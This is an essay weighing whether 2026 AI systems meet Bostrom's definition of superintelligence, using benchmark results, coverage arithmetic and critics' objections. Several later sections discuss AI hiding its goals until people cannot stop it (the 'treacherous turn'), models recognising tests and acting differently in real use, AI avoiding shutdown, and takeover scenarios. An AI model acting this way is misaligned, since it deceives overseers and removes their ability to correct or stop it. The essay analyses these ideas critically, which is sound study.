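Errors add up over a long job. ORGWorld tests whether a model can handle changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules through a simulated nine-hour workday without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%.

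If Fable 5.2 had the same independent chance of success every day, it would get through a five-day week without a failed day only 16% of the time. People have bad days too, and a worker who fails one day can often fix the problem the next, so the figure needs to be compared with a human score. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model greatly exceeds competent employees at office work.

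Good evidence about social skill is scarce. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) retells an experiment in which the startup Andon Labs had a version of Claude manage the staff of a real shop in San Francisco. Claude fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it was slow to act because the employee handbook had disappeared from its working memory. Most managers would have noticed the problem much sooner, even without a handbook. The experiment involved only one shop and an older model, and the trouble came from memory at least as much as from any failure to understand people.

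#### Physical skill

Bostrom allows for a superintelligence that can't dance a mazurka, which suggests that clumsiness alone shouldn't disqualify a system, but directing a body also takes perception and planning. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models attempt ten tasks by controlling a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. This is remarkable for a general-purpose language model, but nobody would say that a person greatly exceeds humans if they failed 39 times out of 100 at directing their own body. Much of the world's work is physical, so anyone who excludes it from the "domains of interest" should say so.

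In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He notes that this excludes dealing with the physical world and with other people, and therefore most actual jobs. Mollick is enthusiastic about Fable 5.2 and used it extensively before its release, but even by this limited definition he calls it only "almost" AGI, because it is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. If he is right, the model falls short of a standard much lower than superintelligence.

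### Counting the domains

Adding up such results requires a list of domains, and different lists can produce different answers. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* has a measure that makes this easy to see. Coverage is the share of task families in which the AI's lead over the experts reaches a set margin:

$$\Gamma = \frac{\text{number of families in which } m \geq \zeta}{N}$$

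Here $N$ is the number of families, $m$ is the lead in standard errors and $\zeta$ is the margin. Among other conditions, the paper requires coverage of at least 95% for superintelligence. It also requires every family to reach the margin, which would make coverage 100%, and keeps the 95% figure only as a reminder. Bostrom's "virtually all" is closer to 95% than to 100%.

Suppose each of ten families contains 100 tasks scored from 0 to 100, and the gap between the AI and the experts has a standard deviation of 20 points across the tasks in a family. The standard error of the average gap in each family is then $20/\sqrt{100} = 2$ points. The paper's suggested margin of 2 standard errors is a lead of 4 points. A margin of 10 is a lead of 20 points, which is a more plausible reading of "greatly". The leads below are invented, but they roughly follow the pattern of the real results.

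| Task family | AI's lead in points | $m$ | Passes at margin 2 | Passes at margin 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 40 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Computer security | 30 | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Programming | 24 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Legal research | 10 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Medical diagnosis | 8 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Translation | 6 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Planning research | −6 | −3 | No | No |
| Graphic design | −10 | −5 | No | No |
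| Managing staff | −14 | −7 | No | No |
| Steering a robot | −30 | −15 | No | No |

Coverage is 60% at the lower margin and 30% at the higher one. Half of the AI's victories disappear when "exceeds" becomes "greatly exceeds".

An evaluator can also change the result by changing the list, even if the AI and all the scores stay the same. In the next table, only the list changes. Where a family is split, each part has the same lead as the original family.

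| List of families | Number | Coverage at margin 2 | Coverage at margin 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 10 | 60% | 30% |
| Without managing staff or steering a robot | 8 | 75% | 38% |
| Theorems, security and programming each split into three | 16 | 75% | 56% |
| Managing staff split into hiring, training, scheduling and settling disputes | 13 | 46% | 23% |
| Theorems, security and programming only | 3 | 100% | 100% |

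Only the shortest list makes the AI a superintelligence, and few people would accept three technical subjects as virtually all domains of interest. Splitting one subject into many families can raise coverage nearly as much while making the list look more thorough. Mathematics journals use a standard classification with 63 main subjects. If an evaluator made each of them a family, there would be 72 families in all, and the AI would pass in 68 at the lower margin. Its coverage would be 94%, even though it can't plan research, design a poster, manage staff or steer a robot.

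Real tests involve the same choice. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance, law and materials science. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate, and they criticise rival benchmarks for choosing domains by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. They want to track the most advanced models, so it makes sense to concentrate on work valuable enough to justify the cost of running one. But a system that beat every expert on GDPx would have shown superiority in the fields where its developers have most reason to improve it, and it would still need testing in the rest.

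The leading models also have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Kan and colleagues found that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra led their benchmark overall but was also weak at software engineering. Changing the weight of one subject can therefore change which model looks most intelligent. These scores compare models with one another and don't measure how far any of them is from human performance.

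An evaluator would be sensible to fix the list of task families and their weights before anyone sees the scores. The evaluator could weight each family by the hours people spend on it, or draw tasks at random from all paid work. Neither method is neutral. Weighting by hours would give shop work far more influence than mathematics, although a breakthrough in mathematics might matter more to the future. But readers could at least see the evaluator's assumptions.

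### "Humans"

The table below compares AI with a typical adult, the best specialist in each field, and a large organisation such as a company or research community. "Probably" marks a judgement that goes beyond what anyone has directly tested.

| Ability | Median person | Best individual | Large organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Far ahead | Far ahead | Ahead on some famous problems |
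| Designing proteins | Far ahead | Unknown | Unknown |
| Learning an unfamiliar game | About level | Probably not far ahead | Probably not far ahead |
| Work at a research institute | Probably ahead | Behind | Behind |
| Freelance projects | Probably ahead on many | Behind on most | Behind on most |
| Managing a shop's staff | Unknown | Probably behind | Probably behind |
| Steering a humanoid body | Probably behind | Probably behind | Probably behind |
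| **Superintelligent overall?** | **Arguable** | **No** | **No** |

In the row on research work, the choice of which humans to compare AI with matters a lot. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra failed to match Epoch's staff, who were hired for their skill at this work. A typical adult asked to design and run an experiment on language models would probably do much worse than either model. The 65% is therefore evidence against superintelligence if AI has to beat specialists, but mild evidence for it if AI has to beat ordinary people. The freelance results are similar, because most people can't produce an architect's drawings or edit a video to a client's satisfaction.

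The median person is harder to outperform than this suggests. People are typically good at remembering what they agreed last month, looking after children, calming an angry customer and finding their way around a strange kitchen. An AI that outperforms them in every university subject may do worse at many of these tasks. Someone could reasonably conclude that the AI of 2026 greatly exceeds the median person in virtually all domains if they leave out physical skill, as Bostrom apparently would, and weight fields by how much study they require, but could reasonably deny it if they count what people do all day. Bostrom's wording in chapter 2 is compatible with either conclusion.

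The comparison with the best individuals is much less open to dispute. A model that can't match ordinary employees at their own jobs can't greatly outperform the best people at those jobs. The only real counterargument rests on Bostrom's chapter 3 wording, which requires superiority only in "many" very general domains. A defender could list mathematics, programming, computer security and recall of scientific literature. These are large and valuable fields, but "very general" seems to describe abilities that people need almost everywhere, such as planning, judgement and learning from experience. The work tests show that AI is weaker in these abilities.

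Mathematics is again the exception when AI is compared with organisations. AI guided by one person settled the Riemann hypothesis, which the whole mathematical community, loosely a very large organisation, had failed to do for 167 years. Few other results of 2026 bear directly on DeepMind's comparison with tens of thousands of experts. Even for mathematics, the result doesn't quite meet DeepMind's standard of reliable superiority, because nobody knows how many other equally difficult problems Anthropic's models have tried and failed to solve.

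### "Any intellect"

Each of these results belongs to a slightly different kind of system:

- Claude and an expert number theorist found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
- An OpenAI model working mostly from single prompts produced the October results.
- GPT-6.2, with specialised biology models, designed the proteins.
- GPT-6.2 Astra, with software that preserved its reasoning, reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

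Any of them could be the intellect in Bostrom's definition, but anyone applying the definition has to choose one and use it throughout. The Riemann proof, the protein designs, Astra's hacking and Fable 5.2's simulated workdays are the best results of several companies' products and some of their employees, so crediting them all to "AI" describes an intellect that doesn't exist.

A company could build something like it by writing a program that sent each job to whichever model did it best. The result would count as one system under "any intellect" and would be more capable than any of its parts. It would still fail Epoch's test, because none of the six models met the standard and the program could only choose among their drafts.

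The October results look different depending on whether each attempt counts as a separate intellect or all the attempts count as one. A single attempt had roughly a one in eleven chance of making progress on its problem, while all the attempts together made progress on 372 open problems. Treating them as one intellect seems better for judging what the system can do in the world, since OpenAI could run the attempts side by side and keep the successes. Treating them separately is better for someone who needs a particular problem solved, since running more attempts may not help if the model can't solve it.

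If the system includes a human guide, the human side of the comparison should also have an expert number theorist, along with ordinary mathematical software. Mathematicians had both before 2026 and didn't prove the hypothesis, so Claude and Alpöge together easily qualify as superhuman at this problem. How much Claude could have done without Alpöge is still unknown. Anthropic could investigate this by giving a model several famous unsolved problems, with no suggestions about method, and publishing the failures as well as the successes. Asking a new model to prove the hypothesis again wouldn't settle the question, because the proof is public and the model may have learned from it.

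In September, OpenAI announced that an AI model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Harrison Dupré notes that the announcement led to controversy over who deserved credit. For mathematicians, this is partly a question of fairness. It also makes the model's ability hard to measure against Bostrom's definition, because "helped" could describe anything from checking algebra to finding the main idea.

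### Which verdicts are likely to last

AI's superiority at proving theorems is the most secure of these conclusions. It doesn't depend on the meaning of "greatly", and it would hold even if Alpöge's guidance turned out to be essential, because OpenAI's model made progress on hundreds of problems with hardly any guidance. It would look weaker if people kept solving important problems that the best models had failed to solve. Mathematicians could test this by registering the models' failures before anyone finds a solution.

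It is nearly as clear, for now, that no system is superintelligent in general when compared with the best people in each field. Any reasonable list of domains would include research, design, management and most freelance work. That conclusion would change if AI succeeded where it currently fails. For example, a model could meet Epoch's standard on all 11 tasks, run a shop for a year with better results than an experienced manager, and finish months-long projects without anyone correcting its course.

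Such results would show that AI had caught up with competent professionals, but not that it greatly exceeded the best. Epoch's marking scheme stops at 100%, the Remote Labor Index counts a tie as a success, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of environments that people can already solve. A system twice as good as the best human would score about the same on these tests as one that was barely good enough. Evaluators would need different tests, such as blind comparisons in which judges choose between work by AI and work by the leading people in each field, and record how large the difference is.

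Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 79% in about eight months on the standard setup. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took a little over half as long per task. Progress on well-defined tests has usually outrun progress on open-ended work, so AI systems may take longer to master Epoch's tasks, though they could still do so before 2028.

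## What readers came to attach to the word

Bostrom's definition concerns only performance, so knowing that a system met it wouldn't tell people whether the system was dangerous. But most readers encountered the word in his book, which also argues that a superintelligent mind might appear suddenly, want something terrible and take over the world. The book's blurb compares humanity's future with that of the gorillas, whose fate depends on people, and raises the question of how to make an intelligence explosion "survivable". Critics call these extra assumptions the word's baggage, and they doubt that anyone can now use the word without them.

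### Four claims that go beyond the definition

Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI designs ever better AI, is a claim about how fast intelligence would increase. Bostrom's definition specifies a level of intelligence but not how quickly anyone reaches it. A population that bred itself for intelligence over many centuries might meet the definition without an explosion.

Bostrom had already set out two more of the book's claims in a paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Someone could reject this thesis and keep the definition of superintelligence, because even if great intelligence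 always brought kindness, a kind superintelligence would still meet the definition.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would often pursue the same intermediate ones. They would try to stay in existence, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources, because these things help with almost any project. Even an AI whose only goal was to count grains of sand would have a reason to avoid being switched off. But the thesis applies only to systems with goals that extend into the future, and the definition doesn't require a superintelligence to have any. It would cover a program that answered every question brilliantly but had no goals about what happened afterward.

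A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one project or system to take control of the world. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might gain such a lead and use it to become a "singleton", a single power with no effective rivals. Whether it could do so depends on how strong its rivals are. If five companies built equally capable superintelligences in the same week, all five would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but none would have a decisive strategic advantage.

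These claims are frightening mainly when combined. An AI with a strange goal would have reason to hide that goal while people could still stop the AI, and to act on it once they couldn't. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". But an AI that turned on its makers without a decisive advantage would have to deal with other AIs that might not join it.

Bostrom's vocabulary probably encouraged readers to attach those claims to the word. In the 2012 paper he used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which makes a superintelligence sound like a superb strategist pursuing a goal. His 2014 definition refers to "cognitive performance", which also covers systems that have no goals.

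### The equation behind the explosion

Bostrom summarises the speed of an intelligence explosion as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

where $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is "optimization power", the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and $R$ is "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. Suppose AI does nearly all the research, so that $O$ rises in proportion to $I$. What happens next depends on $R$. The systems below all start at the same level and initially improve at a rate of 10% a year.

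| As intelligence rises, difficulty... | Years to double | Years to double again |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion | 5 | 2.5 |
| Stays the same | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Rises in proportion | 10 | 20 |
| Rises with the square | 15 | 60 |

In the first row, intelligence would in theory become infinite after ten years. In the last two rows, the growth rate falls even though the AI keeps getting better at working on itself.

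Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, calls the equation "decorative rather than quantitative", and nobody has a unit for $I$ or $R$. But the equation helps show what people disagree about. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, collects three doubts. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has since become one of the best-known people warning about AI, suspected that growing complexity might stall AI progress, which would put it in the lower rows of the table. Katja Grace, who studied the history of technology, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster, so a large increase in $O$ might achieve less than the equation implies. The economist Robin Hanson thought intelligence was just a name for having many good mental tools, in which case there is no single place to improve it, and no single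 project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

### What readers made of the book

Grace also ran the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which began in September 2014. One participant suggested that the emphasis on "superintelligence" might hinder clear thinking, and proposed borrowing the philosopher David Chalmers's idea of a self-amplifying capacity, an ability that helps its owner gain more of the same ability. Skill at programming AI is an obvious candidate. People could then ask whether a system with more of that capacity would also have more power to do something that matters morally, such as causing human extinction.

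This proposal keeps the intelligence explosion but drops the requirement that a system be broadly capable, so a system could be alarming by this standard even if it were very bad at medicine and law.

Other readers took Bostrom's possibilities for predictions. *Machine Smart*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, says he believes that an AI "may (and likely will)" improve itself within seconds, hours or days. Bostrom does discuss a "fast takeoff" on roughly that timescale, but Brundage reports that he also takes a moderate one seriously and doesn't exclude a slow one. Brundage also complains about newspaper articles that dismissed the book by listing things AI couldn't do in 2015. Bostrom had never said that superintelligence was close. He thought keeping it safe was so hard that people should start work decades ahead.

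#### Possible or likely?

Ben Goertzel, a researcher who was trying to build AGI, made the most detailed of these early criticisms. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) agrees that superintelligence is possible and that self-improving machines could well produce it. He objects that Bostrom shows only that a catastrophe is possible and then writes as though it were likely. For instance, Bostrom titled a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" but included no matching chapter on utopia.

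Goertzel thinks the orthogonality thesis is weak in this way because it concerns what could happen "in principle". The laws of thermodynamics would in principle let someone's head reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, he says, but nobody worries about it. He argues that people will design and teach real AIs rather than pick them at random from all possible minds, and that this should affect the AIs' goals.

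Pointing out that AIs aren't random is a fair reply to anyone who infers danger from orthogonality alone. But Bostrom gave another reason for worry in the 2012 paper, where he wrote that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, than one with human-like values. That claim is about what engineers are likely to produce, so the reply doesn't answer it. It is also the claim to which language models are most relevant.

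Goertzel is sceptical of instrumental convergence too. He argues that if powerful AIs competed, those willing to create successors quite unlike themselves might beat those that insisted on preserving themselves or their goals. Bostrom had granted some of this. He expected software that can copy itself to care less about the survival of any particular copy, and he listed cases in which an agent would deliberately change its own goals, for example to make its promises believable. But he thought an agent would usually protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later.

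That also answers Wilks's complaint that Bostrom gives no reason why a superintelligence able to override its programming would keep fixed goals, though the reason persuades only if the system already cares about distant outcomes. Wilks is more convincing when he asks why several superintelligences wouldn't cooperate, and when he points out that Bostrom assumes an AI built around inference and goals, at a time when the field had moved to learning from huge quantities of data. He thought the book resembled science fiction, and compared its AI with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001* that kills its crew.

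#### Superintelligence as a set of services

The most developed alternative to Bostrom's picture came from his own institute at Oxford. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed that very advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a limited task and then stopping. One service might design a bridge, another look for weaknesses in the design and a third estimate the cost, while people choose among the options. Services could also develop new services, so AI could improve AI very quickly without any single system improving itself.

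Drexler's collection of services could exceed people at virtually everything. Bostrom's phrase "any intellect" seems broad enough to cover it, so it would be a superintelligence in his sense. There might be an intelligence explosion, but there would be no single agent that wants to keep existing or to rule the world. Drexler didn't think this made AI safe, because people could misuse the services or use them to build a dangerous agent.

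They would also have a commercial reason to build agents, since most customers would rather hand over a whole project than supervise twenty services. By late 2026 this had largely happened, and companies were selling a few general models that could work alone for long periods instead of the many specialised services Drexler described. Still, a model that finishes a job and stops is closer to his picture than to a machine with one lifelong goal. Genewein and colleagues leave the question open for ASI. They can imagine both a vast, tightly coordinated collective of similar systems and a market of very diverse specialists.

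### Do the claims fit language models?

Quillette (2024), in a retrospective on the book's first ten years, notes that the design behind ChatGPT dates from 2017, three years after Bostrom's book. In many of his examples, an AI receives an explicit goal and pursues it literally. In one, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. A language model has been trained on enough human writing to rule out this interpretation. Similarly, Goertzel wrote in 2015 that such examples count against giving AI an explicit formula to maximise, but not necessarily against AI that absorbs human values by dealing with people.

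Bostrom's claim about simple goals has held up poorly for the same reason. A developer who trains a model on human writing gets something like human manners with fairly little effort, and would have to work hard to produce a model whose only goal involved sand. In 2012 Bostrom thought an AI's motives could be far less human-like than an alien's, because the alien would at least have evolved. In the February 2026 interview *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, Gulan Media (2026) asked him which of his old beliefs he had come to doubt. He answered that AI had turned out to be "anthropomorphic" to a considerable extent, and that the period of roughly human-level AI that people can talk to was lasting at least several years.

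People who think the book's claims still hold reply that a system can know what people want without caring about it. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared AI training with human evolution, which favoured people who left descendants but still produced some who became celibate monks. He argued that an AI that mostly does what people want now might stop doing so if it became smarter.

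The monks show that this can happen, but not how often it would. The good behaviour of present models must be some evidence about later ones, but how much depends on whether present models behave the same way when nobody is testing them. Bostrom also said in the Gulan Media interview that leading models can work out that they may have reason to act differently in tests than in real use. He thinks this is the beginning of problems he had predicted on theoretical grounds.

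Passing safety tests is weaker evidence that a model is well-meaning if a treacherous model could recognise the tests. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be well-meaning or treacherous, that a well-meaning model passes each test 99% of the time, and that the results are independent. Ten passes in a row then raise the chance that the model is well-meaning from 50% to 99.9% if a treacherous model can't recognise tests and passes only half of them, but only to 60% if it usually recognises them and passes 95%. So the human-like behaviour of current models counts against Bostrom's old picture, but less than it would if they couldn't recognise tests.

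*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress. They disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and about how relevant it is that current ones are mostly nice. They also disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, and even the lower figure is far too high to call the idea obsolete.

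Bostrom's readers often pictured an intelligence explosion as a single program rewriting itself over a weekend. Kokotajlo's version, as Rodriguez describes it in her introduction to an interview with him, starts when AI can complete research tasks that take people a month, and so can automate the work of an AI company. This would need enormous amounts of computing power and many systems working together. Hanson's doubt that there is any one place to improve intelligence looks weaker now, because training a larger language model tends to improve many abilities at once.

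His other doubt, that one project could leave the rest of the world behind, has held up better, since several companies have models of similar ability. But a small lead could become a large one if progress sped up. If AI's capability doubled every year, on some suitable measure, a company four months ahead would have AI about 26% more capable than its rival's. If it doubled every month, the company's AI would be sixteen times as capable. A decisive advantage is much more plausible with an intelligence explosion than without one, although the definition implies neither the explosion nor the advantage.

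Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method of training language models from human feedback, thinks there is a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year unless developers slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also worries that China could steal it during the intelligence explosion, which would leave the leading companies unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

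Instrumental convergence has become more relevant as models take on longer jobs. A chatbot that writes one reply has little use for money or for staying switched on, but an agent with a month to build a business has some use for both, even if its goals are ordinary and it stops at the end of the month. The associations with an intelligence explosion and power-seeking therefore fit present technology better than the association with a machine that pursues one bizarre goal and takes every instruction literally.

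### Bostrom changes the emphasis

Bostrom's recent writing is more hopeful than the book's reputation. In an interview reported in Al-Sibai (2025), *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, Bostrom named four challenges: aligning AI with human values, governing its use, respecting any moral status that digital minds may have, and making sure that our superintelligence gets along with any others that exist, including alien ones. The last challenge is odd, but in proposing it Bostrom isn't assuming that a superintelligence must be hostile to its equals.

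Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which is ordinary ageing and death. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2026), he replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's title that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

In an invented example, someone expects to live another 40 years, and superintelligence would either kill them at once or give them 1,000 years. If $p$ is the chance that it kills them, they can expect $1000(1-p)$ years with superintelligence, which is more than 40 as long as $p$ is below 96%. Waiting could still be better, because it may make superintelligence safer, and Bostrom thinks a pause near the end of development might be worthwhile.

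The argument counts only people who already exist. Bostrom told Gulan Media that someone who gave equal weight to future generations might prefer a more patient approach, and in a note to the paper he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. As the mathematician Olle Häggström points out in *Full speed ahead*, Bostrom still accepts a substantial risk of extinction but thinks the possible gains outweigh it. So although Bostrom did the most to connect the word "superintelligence" with catastrophe, he doesn't treat catastrophe as part of its meaning.

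### Neither omniscient nor omnipotent

The thousand years in that example depend on another association, that a superintelligence could do almost anything. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders for promoting a story in which "God-like" AI is inevitable. Bostrom's book somewhat encourages readers to think on this scale. Wilks notes that Bostrom's examples of what a superintelligence might do include sending out self-copying space probes at half the speed of light.

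Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with humans, and a mind can greatly exceed humans and still be very limited. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard for ASI but still write that it would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". They list several limits. No signal travels faster than light, building things takes time and materials, and no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Some problems also need an impractical amount of computing in the worst case, although an approximate answer is often good enough.

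Missing information limits even a perfect thinker. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Each thousandfold improvement in the precision of today's measurements then extends the forecast by only about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. A superintelligence could design much better instruments, but it couldn't predict next year's weather by reasoning alone.

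Genewein and colleagues admit that general limits like these rarely settle whether ASI could do a particular thing. Curing ageing and restoring the climate of 1800 may or may not be possible. An argument that relies on a cure for ageing, as Bostrom's surgery analogy does, needs evidence from biology as well as a forecast about AI.

The limits are less reassuring to people who fear a takeover. A system could overthrow a government without breaking any law of physics, and Christiano thinks that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that would leave people little chance of controlling it. Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AI to be held back at first because it can't act directly on the physical world. In his scenario, it then has car factories converted to make robots and builds a robot economy within months. Someone who thinks factories and supply chains change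 more slowly would expect this to take years. People can disagree about how much power intelligence brings without assuming it brings omnipotence.

### Warnings worth keeping

Bostrom intended some of these associations. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview about the book, he said that one of his aims was to draw attention to the idea that success in AI might be the most important event in history and might bring an existential risk. If people now associate "superintelligence" with danger, he has partly succeeded. Brundage thought the book's main achievement was to demolish the assumption that people could go on ignoring the subject, and that the book would remain useful even if no single superintelligence ever came to dominate.

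Defenders of the word "superintelligence" can compare it with "radioactive". To a physicist, "radioactive" means that a material has unstable atomic nuclei, which doesn't imply that it will hurt anyone. Most people hear a warning, and they are right to ask questions before they handle the material. The association also makes some people afraid of harmless things (bananas are very slightly radioactive), but few would want to replace the word with one that sounded safe.

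The comparison works only if the warning points people towards the right dangers. Someone who has learned to watch for one scheming machine may pay too little attention to a government that uses obedient AI to oppress people, or to many ordinary systems that compete until nobody is in control. Bostrom named both risks to Gulan Media. Wilks quotes the analyst Edward Geist, who argued in 2017 that AI could threaten human survival just by making existing weapons faster, cheaper and deadlier. Someone who finds a flaw in one of the four claims may also dismiss the other three, even though an intelligence explosion could be disastrous without orthogonality playing any part.

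A defender can accept all this and still prefer a word that causes too much caution to one that causes too little. Needless alarm about a harmless system might delay it by a few years, while misplaced trust in a dangerous one could be catastrophic. Bostrom's surgery argument is a reason to doubt that delay does so little harm, since around 60 million people die every year. But that objection also relies on what readers attached to the word, because it assumes that a superintelligence could have saved most of those people.

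## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale

The prefix "super" means "above", which suggests that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale, with mice low, people higher and a superintelligence higher still. Some critics say there is no such scale, so the phrase "smarter than humans" has no meaning. If they are right, Bostrom's definition relies on a meaningless comparison, which is a worse problem than vagueness.

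### Many abilities and no ladder

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects that Bostrom's book treats intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness in decibels. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its other abilities are weak compared with ours. Kelly expects AI to exceed people in many ways too, but thinks "no one entity will do all we do better".

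Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He grants that intelligence may have many dimensions, but points out that playing centre field in baseball does too. Every major-league centre fielder runs, throws and hits far better than Felten does, so we can say they are all better at the position without combining the skills into one score.

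One mind dominates another, in the mathematical sense, if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. The example below compares two invented systems with the best humans in each field.

| | Mathematics | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Best humans | 50 | 50 |
| System A | 90 | 80 |
| System B | 90 | 30 |

A single overall score could give mathematics a weight of $w$ and negotiation a weight of $1-w$. System A's lead over the humans is then $40w + 30(1-w)$, which is positive for every weight from 0 to 1, so people who disagree about which skill matters more will still agree that A is ahead. System B's lead is $40w - 20(1-w)$, or $60w - 20$, which is positive only if mathematics gets more than a third of the weight. Two people who weight the skills differently could therefore disagree about whether B is smarter than humans without either being mistaken.

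The units also matter. If an examiner replaces every score $x$ with $x^2/100$, which preserves their order, System B now comes out ahead whenever mathematics has more than 22% of the weight. System A stays ahead whatever the examiner does, as long as higher scores remain higher.

Bostrom's 2014 definition requires only comparisons of this kind, domain by domain, so Kelly's main objection doesn't apply to it. Using the definition doesn't require ranking a dolphin against an octopus, or one superintelligence against another. But the AI of 2026 has uneven capabilities and looks more like System B. Kelly's objection is reasonable for systems like that, because we can't say whether they are "smarter than humans" without deciding how much each ability counts.

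Kelly also argues that no mind can be the best at everything, because engineering always involves trade-offs and specialised machines will outperform a general-purpose one. That is plausible for machines with equal resources. But a superintelligence has to outperform people, not specialised machines, and it may have far more resources than a person. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a 100-megawatt data centre uses five million times as much. The system could also contain specialised parts and send each job to the right one.

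The more abilities are compared, the less likely it is that one mind is better than another at all of them. If ten abilities were completely unrelated, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds would be better at all ten is 1 in 512. The chance would be much higher if the abilities usually rose together.

Vincent Müller, the philosopher who surveyed experts with Bostrom, makes a related criticism in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He writes that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "seem to assume" that intelligence has one dimension and that intelligent agents are well-ordered, meaning that anyone could rank them from least to most intelligent. He adds that neither discusses intelligence at any length.

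Müller's objection is a little unfair to Bostrom, who doubted that an IQ of 6,455 would mean anything and described three forms of superintelligence with different strengths. But his equation for the intelligence explosion represents intelligence as a single quantity, $I$. If there is no such quantity, a system might improve very quickly at programming and slowly at everything else, and the equation wouldn't describe it. The objection therefore weakens the argument for an explosion more than it weakens the definition.

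### Surroundings and equipment

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on its situation. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary, which says that a brain is one piece of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and that people's environment currently limits their intelligence more than their brains do. Chollet also relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems.

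The theorem is correct, but most of the problems it covers have no pattern, while real problems usually have one. Fruit tends to grow where it grew last year, and a mind that notices this will find more food than one that doesn't. One mind can therefore be better than another at the problems that come up in practice, and Bostrom's "domains of interest" need not include any others.

Chollet is right that a genius raised without language or schooling would achieve very little. However, an evaluator can control for surroundings by giving a person and an AI the same library, tools, colleagues and deadline. If the AI still does much better, surroundings can't explain the difference.

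Chollet's essay mainly argued against the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Mind Matters (2018) quotes Chollet's observation that billions of human brains have existed and none has designed an intelligence greater than its own. This is good evidence that one person can't do it alone, but much weaker evidence that a company with thousands of researchers, or a system that can copy itself, can't.

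Chollet has since described intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", a remark that Towell quotes and mostly disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. On Chollet's view, raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, and at some point the ball is nearly perfect. If the ratio measures how efficiently a mind turns experience into skill, people do very well. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age thirteen, while developers have trained large models on more than ten trillion, over 100,000 times as many.

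Bostrom's definition concerns performance, so a system could meet it through an enormous amount of training and still have a poor conversion ratio. Even if efficiency has an upper limit, the remark doesn't show that humans are near it. A perfectly efficient learner would still benefit from more speed, memory and data.

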